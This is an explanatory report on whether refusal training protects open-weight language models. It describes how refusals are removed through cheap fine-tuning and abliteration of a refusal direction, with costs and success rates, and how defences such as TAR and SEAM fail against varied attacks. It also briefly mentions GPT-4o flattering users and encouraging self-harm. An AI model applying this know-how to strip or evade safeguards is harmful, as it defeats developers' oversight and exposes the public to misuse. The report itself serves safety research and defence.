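# Whether refusal training protects against misuse of open-weight AI models

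## What is refusal training, and what changes when a model's weights are public?

Refusal training is the stage of building a language model in which the developer teaches it to decline requests the developer judges harmful, such as a request for help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's network. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, are public. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, observe that developers of leading open-weight models usually try to limit misuse by training them to refuse. But anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the refusals through further training or by editing the weights. How much protection refusal training gives therefore depends on who has the weights and what they want to do with them.

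A model's weights are a file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models that the company released in August 2025. The larger has about 117 billion weights, takes up 60.8 gibibytes and runs on a single data-centre graphics processor. The smaller takes up 12.8 gibibytes and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

Publishing the weights is one of several options for giving people access to a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access. They range from models that outsiders cannot use, through chat apps and paid programming interfaces, to downloadable weights and finally the full release of weights, data and code. Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, since their developers keep the training code and data private.

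### How a model learns to refuse

Training has two main phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Pretraining gpt-oss used trillions of word fragments, and the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours. A model learns most of what it knows in this phase, from grammar and cooking to virology and network protocols, because all of it is in the text. After pretraining alone, a model continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to refuse requests.

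In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour using collections of requests it wants the model to answer or refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies written examples of good replies, including refusals, and adjusts the weights to make similar replies more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour replies that score well, such as refusals of harmful requests. The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses both methods, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse with a technique it calls deliberative alignment, in which the model learns the developer's written safety rules and reasons about them before it replies.

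Refusal training scores a model's outputs, not its knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that this knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change afterwards. Refusal training can therefore fully meet its own standard and still leave the model with all the hazardous chemistry knowledge it had before.

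Instead of relying on refusals, a developer can try to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model. OpenAI filtered the pretraining text for gpt-oss, with particular attention to hazardous biology. Other developers try "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase particular knowledge, although *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes such methods as still early-stage and technically demanding. If filtering works, removing the model's refusals won't expose the hazardous knowledge unless someone trains the missing material back in. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has had both successes and failures, with gpt-oss among the failures.

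### Capability and disposition

The underlying distinction is between what a model can do and what it tends to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them, and alignment as the propensity to use those capabilities in line with human intentions. DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 makes a similar distinction. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the company distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that can deceive but has no tendency to.

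Refusal is a disposition, and a capability test that ignores this can give badly misleading results. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave the released version of gpt-oss a set of long-form questions about biological threats. It scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. A model with no biological knowledge would have scored the same, so the score doesn't show what gpt-oss could have written.

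Dombrowski and colleagues get round this by measuring disposition and capability separately. To measure disposition, they ask a model openly dangerous questions and record its compliance rate, the share it answers. To measure capability, they use nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which are innocuous enough that models rarely refuse them. As a further precaution, they count as the answer whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the model's first output, so they get an answer even from a model that was about to refuse. The multiple-choice score is only a stand-in for real dangerous skill, but it lets researchers ask whether a safeguard has reduced a capability or merely suppressed it.

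A disposition to refuse can still be useful. A capability does no harm if nobody can get the model to use it, and a company that keeps the weights on its own machines can do much to prevent people from getting the model to use it.

### One request, two destinations

Suppose someone asks a company-hosted model for working code to break into a hospital's network. The request is tied to an account. An input filter, which is a separate program from the model, may block the request before the model runs. If it doesn't, the model may refuse. If the model complies, an output filter may catch the reply. Monitoring can also flag the account over a series of messages that each look innocent, and staff can then close it. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes a similar setup at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where automated systems screen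 queries for hacking and biological-weapons risks and the company can shut accounts down.

A person who downloads a model can run it on their own computer. The released version may well refuse a harmful request, but the refusal has no further consequence. The person can rephrase the request a thousand times without anyone tracking the attempts.

| Protection | Model hosted by its developer | Downloaded copy |
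|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Present; the user cannot edit the weights | Present in the released version; the user can remove it |
| Knowledge left out in training | Present if the developer filtered the data | The same, until someone trains it back in |
| Input and output filters | The company runs them on every request | Only if the user chooses to run them |
| Monitoring | The company can watch for patterns of abuse | None by the developer |
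| Rate limits and account bans | Available | No account to limit or ban |
| Later fixes | Reach every user at once | Reach only users who install them |
| Withdrawal | The company can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |

The hosted column lists measures a company can take, but not every company takes all of them, and none works perfectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attackers who set out to defeat such safeguards still succeed at a high rate. A hosted model also keeps its advantages only as long as its weights stay secret, although the same report identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

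The downloaded column also needs a qualification, because many open-weight models run behind filters and logs added by the businesses using them. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA that open weights often arrive as bare files, and that the organisation running them may have to supply the controls a hosting company would otherwise provide. OpenAI gives the same warning to businesses that build on gpt-oss. A bank with a customer-service bot has good reason to add these controls, but someone planning an attack runs the model himself and will not install a filter to block his own requests. Casper and colleagues think it is worthwhile for developers to ship a filter with the weights, but they also say that anyone who has the model can trivially disable it.

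Once a model's weights are public, only the safeguards built into them remain. Dombrowski and colleagues sort safeguards into four kinds: limiting what a model can do, aligning its behaviour so that it refuses, controlling it from outside with tools such as filters, and restricting who gets access. The last two require the developer to control how users reach the model, so they stop working after publication. Capability limits still work, but if the developer didn't build them in during training, refusal is the only safeguard that comes with the download.

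DeepSeek's server-side guardrails do not ship with a model's weights. 刘 reports that the company therefore assesses open release and hosted service separately, and that it leaves those guardrails out when testing every model it proposes to publish.

### Release cannot be recalled

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest model hub. If someone had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed the copies already downloaded. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that it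 cannot add mitigations or revoke access after release.

A hosting platform can still delete a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but notes that motivated ones can find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that anyone with a copy can also compress it to run with less computing power, build it into an autonomous agent and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge.

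When someone discovers a new trick against a hosted model, the company can patch the model and the trick may stop working. But no patch can reach the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a new way to strip refusal works on all of them permanently. A refusal that resists every method known on release day still has to face the methods of later years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore puts testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, before release. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, make the related complaint that developers of earlier open-weight models estimated harm by checking how often the model refused unsafe prompts, which measures the released version and not what a determined attacker would turn it into.

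### Ways round a refusal

When a model refuses to answer, a user can try a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the refusal without changing the weights. Jailbreaks work on both hosted and downloaded models, but a hosted model still has filters and monitoring, and the user may lose their account for trying. The user may also have to redo the jailbreak for the next question.

Changing the weights is a more thorough way to remove refusals. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a comparatively small set of examples. Abliteration requires no training and instead edits out a direction in the model's internal activations on which refusal largely depends. Either method takes some skill and hardware, but afterwards the user can ask in plain words. Dombrowski and colleagues say that attacks of this sort apply only to open-weight models. That is slightly too strong, because some companies let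 customers fine-tune a hosted model through a paid interface, and researchers have weakened safeguards this way too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting open weights, insists that the weakness isn't exclusive to open models, and these attacks are some of the evidence for that. Still, a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training examples and withdraw the fine-tuned model.

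The remaining route is to download a copy that someone else has already changed. This takes no more skill than downloading the original, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of such text models in circulation. Even if removing refusal takes an expert, that expert can publish the result for everyone else to use. Any estimate of how many people refusal stops therefore has to consider who could find a refusal-removed version, as well as who could make one.

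### Protective weight

How much protection refusal gives an open-weight release needs a measure, and a measure needs a comparison. The protective weight of refusal training is the harm it prevents compared with releasing the same model without refusal training:

*protective weight = expected harm if the model goes out without refusal training − expected harm if it goes out with it*

Both terms assume that the model is released, so protective weight differs from marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. A release might add a great deal of risk while the model's refusals prevent very little of it. The subtraction also excludes refusals that prevent nothing, such as one where the person then finds the same instructions with a search engine.

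The expected harm that refusal training prevents is a sum over potential misusers. Each person adds the harm they would do with the model's help, multiplied by the chance that refusal stops them, meaning that they don't jailbreak the model, alter it, find an altered copy or get the help elsewhere. People who would do more harm may well be less likely to be stopped, and much of the disagreement comes from some people focusing on the potential harm and others on the chance of stopping it.

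One side holds that a removable safeguard should be given no weight as protection against serious misuse. On this view, building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid takes months of persistence, and anyone that persistent will not be stopped by refusals they can remove in an afternoon. Because the chance of stopping such people is close to zero, refusal training barely reduces the expected harm, however large that harm would be. This position is compatible with open release. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss on the assumption that attackers would remove the refusals, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* starts from a similar premise about lost control but concludes that developers should not openly release the most capable systems.

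Defenders of refusal training point out that most people use a model as it was released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users will lack "the skill or incentive" to remove safeguards, though it also names highly motivated attackers as a concern. Much harm comes from people acting on impulse, in anger or in distress, who ask once and may give up if the model refuses. There may be a great many of these people, and small harms add up. In other settings, obstacles deter people even when they can be overcome, and the effect of removing a model from a hosting site suggests that the same is true here.

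Both sides can agree on how easily refusal training can be removed. They disagree about whether most of the harm comes from a few determined people or many casual ones, and about how much it matters that people can download copies with refusal already removed. Users of these copies don't need the skill to remove refusal themselves, but they still need a reason to misuse the model.

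## How easily can refusal be removed, and what does removal cost the model?

Researchers have used a few dollars' worth of computing to remove most refusals from models of up to about 70 billion weights. The altered models usually score about as well as before on general tests. Larger models need more hardware, and there is less evidence about them.

### Fine-tuning

Early evidence comes from fine-tuning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The released model scored 5 on 0.3% of the instructions. After further training on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers, it scored 5 on 50%, and after training on fifty such pairs, on 80%. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples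 to train a model to be safe, whereas the ten-example run updated the weights only five times.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, on harmful examples through OpenAI's paid service. For less than 20 cents, ten examples raised the share of responses graded most harmful from 1.8% to 88.8%. That price is for a hosted model, so it isn't evidence of what an attack on open weights costs. The attack does show that a hosting company's inspection of training examples can fail, because as far as the researchers could tell, theirs set off none of OpenAI's checks. They got a similar result with ten examples that contained nothing harmful and only trained the model to be obedient.

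Refusal can also weaken when nobody is trying to remove it. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of the model's answers that received the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Two other harmless collections had similar effects. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless. Mixing examples of refusal into the new training data reduced the damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not fully prevent it.

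This accidental loss is much smaller than the loss from a deliberate attack, and the figures come from two 2023 models, so they may not hold for current ones. But it affects people who don't want to misuse the model. A company that adapts an open-weight model into a homework tutor may assume that the original refusals are still there, and its users will assume so too. Anyone who argues that most people use a model as released has to account for people who use somebody else's adaptation without knowing what it changed.

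Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned a model ten times larger, which had been the most capable open-weight model at its release. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's 70 billion original weights unchanged, so a single graphics processor was enough. The work cost less than $200, including generating the training examples. The released version refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the altered version refused 5. On a second set of 520 requests, the altered version also refused 5.

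The altered model was not noticeably less capable. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects, rose from 62% to 63%. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense by asking how everyday situations continue, its score rose from 82% to 83%.

The price has fallen since. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. This price isn't quite comparable with the earlier one because it covers only processor time. But *Badllama 3* also reports that the processor time needed fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The changes can be saved as an add-on file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone can attach to their own copy of Llama 3. At these prices, cost is no longer a barrier to altering a model of this size, though doing so still takes some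 technical skill.

### Suppressing a direction

Abliteration relies on a finding about what happens inside a model when it refuses.

As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layers use. A list of numbers can be treated as a point in space, and a direction in that space can correspond to a property of the text, such as its language or topic. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that corresponds to refusal in each of 13 chat models, which came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. For each model, they took the difference between the average activations for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones as a candidate direction.

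Suppose the activations were only two numbers long, and refusal lay along the first axis. A harmful request might produce the activation (3, 4), where the 3 is the pull towards refusing and the 4 stands for everything else the model has worked out about the request. Suppressing the refusal direction means subtracting whatever part of the activation lies along it:

*new activation = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4)*

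The pull towards refusing is gone and the 4 is unchanged. In a real model the list has thousands of entries and the refusal direction is spread across many of them, but the subtraction is the same. The example also shows why the edit might do the model little harm, since removing a direction that carries only refusal would leave the other information in the list intact.

Arditi and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful requests. The models refused nearly all of them at first, but far fewer after the researchers suppressed the direction. When the researchers instead added the direction while the models read 100 harmless requests, the models began refusing those. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

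These two experiments provide causal evidence because the researchers kept the requests the same and changed the activations. Removing the direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. If the researchers had only observed that harmful requests produce large values along the direction, the direction might have been a by-product, perhaps a trace of violent vocabulary, that plays no part in the decision to refuse.

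The experiments don't establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. *Minionese* (2026) summarises later work by Zhao and colleagues that separates harm from refusal. In their account, a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak keeps it from refusing.

Changing the weights so that the model never produces anything along the direction makes the suppression permanent. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at less than $5 for a model with 70 billion weights. Unlike fine-tuning on harmful examples, the method requires no harmful answers for the model to imitate.

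The edit does not always make the model comply, though. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited 70-billion-weight Llama 2 produced harmful answers to only 4.4% when it was also given Meta's default system prompt, standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Without those instructions the figure was 62.9%, so more than a third of the attempts still failed. The second figure is the relevant one for misuse, because a person running the model on their own machine can leave the instructions out.

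### Is one direction enough?

Later researchers have disputed the "single direction" in the paper's title. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by trial and improvement instead of by comparing averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found regions of directions that control refusal. They describe these regions as cones, each made up of a few basic directions (up to five in the models they tested) and every mixture of them in positive amounts.

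They also asked whether the directions all reflected one mechanism. Two directions can be at right angles and still affect each other as the signal passes through later layers. They therefore required that suppressing one direction leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer, and several directions met this stricter standard. In one small Gemma model, suppressing four or more of them together got past more refusals than suppressing the direction that Arditi and colleagues' method finds.

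*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each. Two of these directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that the kinds of refusal share a common core, with additional features that shape how the model words each kind.

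Removing one direction often seems to be enough to disable most refusals, even though other directions also produce them. These additional directions matter for understanding how refusal works, and they may help explain why a single edit sometimes leaves some refusals in place. They do little to make refusal a more reliable safeguard, because researchers found them by suppressing them, and the models then answered harmful requests.

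### What the model loses

Refusal training might still protect against misuse if removing refusal made the model much less capable. Arditi and colleagues tested their edited models on knowledge, reasoning and school arithmetic. In 11 of the 13 models, scores on these tests stayed within the margin of statistical error. The edited models did consistently worse on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The larger Llama 3's score fell from 61.8 to 59.5. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects a model learns to refuse.

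Part of that loss may come from imprecise editing. Wollschläger and colleagues found that suppressing directions chosen to leave harmless replies unchanged reduced the damage on TruthfulQA by 40% on average. One Gemma model's score fell 8.3 points when they suppressed the direction found by averaging, and 4.4 points when they suppressed their own.

The choice of method matters more for arithmetic. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared freely available abliteration tools and measured how much ability models lost with three of them. One of the three searches through many possible edits for a good one, while the other two make a single pass over the model. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems.

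| Model | Original | Search-based tool | Single-pass tool A | Single-pass tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| Average change in points | – | −7.8 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Most of the 7.8-point average drop comes from one model, Yi, which lost 18.8 points. The same tool barely affected Mistral. On MMLU and HellaSwag, none of the three tools lowered the models' average score by as much as one point. Young suggests that whatever produces refusal may overlap with whatever does multi-step arithmetic, which would explain why maths scores fall first. But with three models and one run of each tool, this is a guess. The single-pass tools' results on Yi also show that the damage is avoidable.

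Young counted remaining refusals only for the search-based tool, which left between 2 and 54 per 100 harmful requests, depending on the model. So the single-pass tools may have preserved arithmetic better because they removed less refusal. Young acknowledges that a fair test would compare tools at the same rate of remaining refusals.

*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) covered far more models, 24 in all, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion weights. After abliteration, one model's MMLU score fell by 2.8 percentage points, and no other model's changed by more than 0.6. This is good evidence that abliteration doesn't affect factual knowledge, but weaker evidence about reasoning, because scores on tests like MMLU barely changed in Young's study even when arithmetic scores collapsed. Some of the 24 models also kept nearly all of their refusals, so we can't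 tell from their stable scores how much a successful removal would have harmed performance.

These results give no reason to expect that removing refusal will make a model useless. A careless edit can do significant damage, but a person who gets a bad result can try another method or model.

### Willing is not the same as competent

All of these studies count refusals, and a low count shows only that a model now usually answers. Its answers may still be evasive, incomplete or wrong.

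Even a model's willingness to answer is hard to measure. Several of the studies detect refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "I cannot". This method misses refusals that use unusual wording, and it wrongly counts replies as refusals when they include a warning but still answer. When Young checked 900 replies with a separate program trained to recognise refusals, the share counted as answers rose from 72.2% to 95.7%. Most of the replies that the two methods classified differently kept the disclaimer but supplied the content.

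*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that edited models seldom produced gibberish, but that about two-thirds of their non-refusals reached the test's length limit before finishing. These cut-off replies show that a model started to help, but not whether it could have completed the task.

An edited model can also comply with a narrower range of requests than a headline figure suggests. Hadetskyi and colleagues edited Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to stop it refusing requests about hacking. Its refusals fell from 100% to 7% on their own test requests, but only from 88% to 51% on hacking requests from public test sets. The researchers report that the edited models answered best when a request resembled the examples used to make the edit, and complied less as requests became less similar to those examples.

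The tests of general ability measure competence, but on harmless subjects, and a good score in school maths doesn't establish that a model can write a working cyberattack. Removing a refusal direction cannot give a model knowledge it never had. A small model with a poor grasp of chemistry will answer a dangerous chemistry question poorly once it stops refusing, though it may sound confident. Competence hidden by refusals can only be measured with tests on dangerous subjects, like those run on models with refusal removed by OpenAI and by Dombrowski and colleagues.

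### Does size protect?

The largest open-weight models are the most capable, so it would help if they were also the hardest to remove refusal from. They could be, either because refusal is more firmly embedded in large models or because few people have the hardware to modify them.

There is some evidence that refusal is harder to remove from larger models. Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family seemed to have more refusal directions. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that refusal was spread more widely through very large models, so the narrow edits used in earlier work were no longer enough. But when they applied one standard edit to all 24 of their models, size did not predict the outcome. Refusals fell by 38.9 percentage points in a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, but by only 1.4 points in the 14-billion-weight version. They fell by 22.8 points in Kimi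 K2 and not at all in Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion weights, about an eighth as many as Kimi K2. Hadetskyi and colleagues say that other tools can remove Mistral-Large's refusals, although those tools remove them on every subject at once.

Hardware is a real barrier to removing refusal from the largest models. Kimi K2's weights take up more than 1.1 terabytes, about eighty times as much as the smaller gpt-oss model, which runs on a laptop. Hadetskyi and colleagues rented a machine with eight high-end data-centre processors from Google's cloud service. Their whole study of 24 models took about 600 processor-hours, or a little over three days if all eight processors ran continuously. The three researchers work at a security company, Cracken AI, which wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking tests. A project like this is beyond most individuals but well within reach of a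 small firm.

If one such firm publishes the edited model, no one else has to remove the refusals. Each later user still needs the hardware to run the model, but running it costs the same whether or not it refuses. Someone who can't afford to run Kimi K2 can't misuse it with or without refusals. A model's size can therefore limit the harm its release does, but it doesn't make refusal training more protective when the same release is compared with and without that training. The limit from size may not last long either, since anyone with suitable machines could host the edited version and sell access to it.

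There is less evidence for larger models. At around 70 billion weights, Lermen and colleagues, *Badllama 3*, and Arditi and colleagues all document the removal of refusal, and Lermen's and Arditi's teams also checked general ability. At a trillion weights, Hadetskyi and colleagues document a partial removal from Kimi K2, on one subject, by a company with a practical interest in its success. They mention that other people have published versions of Kimi K2 that refuse between 0 and 20% of harmful requests on all subjects, but they did not study those versions. The claim that anyone can cheaply remove refusal from any open-weight model, whatever its size, is still an extrapolation. It may well be right, but the Kimi K2 study tested the edited model's general knowledge and its willingness to discuss hacking, but not how well it could hack.

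## Are newer models and defences harder to strip of refusal?

Much of the evidence on removing refusal comes from models released in 2023 and 2024. Newer models might resist removal because safety training has improved, or because the developer has added a defence against it. Some newer models keep more of their refusals under older removal methods, but people have published almost complete removals for two of them. Several defences that did well in their inventors' tests did badly when other researchers varied the attack. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model has held up better, although the evidence comes from small models and one subject area.

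### Five pairs of models

The developer of one removal method claims that ordinary abliteration works easily on older models but is "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. Young's *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* tested this claim on five pairs of models, each made up of an older and a newer release from the same family, 9 to 23 months apart. The models in four pairs had 22 to 32 billion weights each, and those in the fifth had 7 and 4 billion.

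Young edited every model with at least three direction-based methods, which suppress one or more refusal directions. He also used an optimisation-based method, which adjusts the weights until the model processes harmful requests more like harmless ones, without looking for a direction. He let each method try up to 100 edits per model and kept the edit that left the fewest refusals, provided that it didn't change the model's response to harmless requests by more than a fixed amount. He then gave the original and edited models 972 harmful requests that he had set aside for testing, and used a separate program called WildGuard to classify which replies were refusals.

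For each pair, the table shows the newer model's refusal rate on these requests minus the older model's, in percentage points. The direction-based column is an average over the methods.

| Older → newer model | Before editing | After direction-based removal | After optimisation-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
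| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

After direction-based removal, newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 point lower to 37 points higher than their predecessors'. After the optimisation-based method, they ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. There is no general trend, and some of the increases have little to do with resistance to removal. The larger of the new Qwen models already refused 13 points more than its predecessor before editing, and that gap was smaller after direction-based removal. Gemma's small increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. On the 772 requests from public test sets, the newer Gemma's refusal rate after removal was 6.8 points lower than the older one's.

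Chance is a bigger problem, because the search for a good edit is partly random and two searches on the same model can produce quite different results. Young searched only once per method on each of the larger models, but he repeated all ten searches on the smallest pair. The share of requests refused changed by a median of 9.4 points between the two runs, and in one case by 25.2. The 14.2-point increase in the bottom right of the table disappeared when he repeated the search.

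From these repeats, Young estimated that the result of a single search has a standard deviation of about 9.2 points. The difference between two searches is noisier:

*√(9.2² + 9.2²) ≈ 13 points*

A gap between two single runs therefore has to be about 26 points to exceed twice the noise. Averaging over three direction-based methods lowers that threshold to about 15 points, and OLMo's increase of 36.9 is far above it. The two largest changes in the optimisation-based column and the smallest pair's direction-based increase also stand out by this measure.

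But this calculation assumes that every model's results vary equally. Results can vary much more for a model that refuses about half of all requests than for one that refuses almost none. When Young allowed for this, only the OLMo increase exceeded the noise, and even that did not if the variation was at the upper end of his estimate. Ten repeats were too few to show which assumption was better.

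The OLMo result is still the best evidence that a newer model can be harder to edit. One direction-based method left the older OLMo refusing 3.6% of requests and the newer one refusing 65.0%, although the unedited models refused almost equally often. Young checked the result with a second automatic judge because the first, WildGuard, comes from the same developer as OLMo and shares some training data with it. With the second judge, the average increase was 32.3 points instead of 36.9.

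However, the newer OLMo resisted only one family of methods. The optimisation-based method reduced its refusal rate to 10.8%, and a copy that someone else had edited and published refused only 0.7%. Similarly, a published copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4%, compared with 14.0% for Young's best version. Both published copies' average scores on tests of general ability stayed within a point of the originals'. Young limited his searches to 100 candidate edits and capped how much an edit could change the model, but a real attacker has no such limits. His searches were also short. A typical search on the larger models took 18 minutes for a direction-based method and 81 minutes for the optimisation-based one, on a single processor. His figures therefore show how much refusal survives a modest effort, and a more persistent attacker could remove more of it.

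Young ran the optimisation-based method only once on each of the larger models, so the results are weak evidence about whether it handles new models better. Nobody has checked WildGuard's judgements on edited models against people's. The paired models also differ in size and architecture, so something other than better safety training may have made the newer OLMo more resistant.

### Ways to defend refusal

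A developer can also set out to make refusal survive an attack. The proposed defences differ in what they change about the model.

In some defences, the developer suppresses the model's refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway, so that refusal comes to depend on something else. Young reports that a method of this kind by Yu and colleagues cut an attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. Xie and colleagues, who suppressed the direction at random during training, cut attack success by about 95%.

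Other defences spread refusal across the answer. An ordinary refusal is largely settled in its opening words, which gives an attacker a small target. Abu Shairah and colleagues did this by training models to give extended refusals. According to Young, abliteration reduced these models' refusals by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in ordinary models.

Other defences are designed to mislead attackers looking for the refusal direction. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes adding a decoy to a finished model's weights, so that an attacker removes the decoy and leaves refusal in place. Young reports that this cut one attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 88.7% to 18%. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) replaces the activations that lead to refusal with random substitutes and adjusts later parts of the model to read them. After abliteration, the defended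 Llama-3-8B scored only 2.16 points higher on refusal than the undefended model. Gemma-2-9B scored 14.70 points higher, but it produced harmful answers about as often as before.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, go after the measurement that abliteration depends on, the gap between the model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests. INSEP trains the model to make the two groups of requests overlap along the refusal direction, which means lowering their separability:

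*separability = (harmful average − harmless average)² ÷ (harmful variance + harmless variance)*

Suppose harmful requests average 3 along the direction, harmless ones average 0, and each group has a variance of 0.5. The separability is then 3² ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 9. If training lowers the harmful average to 0.5, the separability falls to 0.25, and subtracting the direction removes little of the difference between the groups. Dividing by the variances prevents the model from lowering the separability just by shrinking all its activations. The training also penalises the model when it stops refusing harmful requests, so refusal has to persist in a form that subtracting the direction doesn't remove.

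None of these methods is designed mainly to stop harmful fine-tuning, which needs a different defence. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model so that it still refuses afterwards. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) also examines a later method, SEAM, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability by linking harmful and harmless tasks inside the model.

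### When the attack changes

The TAR paper presented its method as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks it considered. But the same year, Qi and colleagues reported in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), according to Young's summary, that small changes to an attack can reverse the conclusion that a safeguard is durable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that both Qi's team and a later one led by Che found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly. TAR also made models less fluent and less capable on unrelated tasks.

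Kuo and colleagues attacked the TAR and SEAM defences with abliteration, which requires no fine-tuning. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with each defence and with neither, using harmful requests from three test sets. On the first set, abliteration raised the share of requests that got harmful answers from 13% to 85% with no defence, from 2% to 73% with SEAM, and from 5% to 26% with TAR. On the other two sets, the abliterated SEAM model gave harmful answers to 96% and 93% of requests. TAR's results on those sets are unclear, because the paper gives both 62% and 68% for one set, and both 33% and 77% for the other.

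These rates favour the attacker because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as successful if any version produced a harmful answer. With one version picked at random, the SEAM model gave harmful answers to only 4–5% of requests. But an attacker can test the versions first, and using the ten that did best on a separate set of requests raised the success rate to between 70% and 96%.

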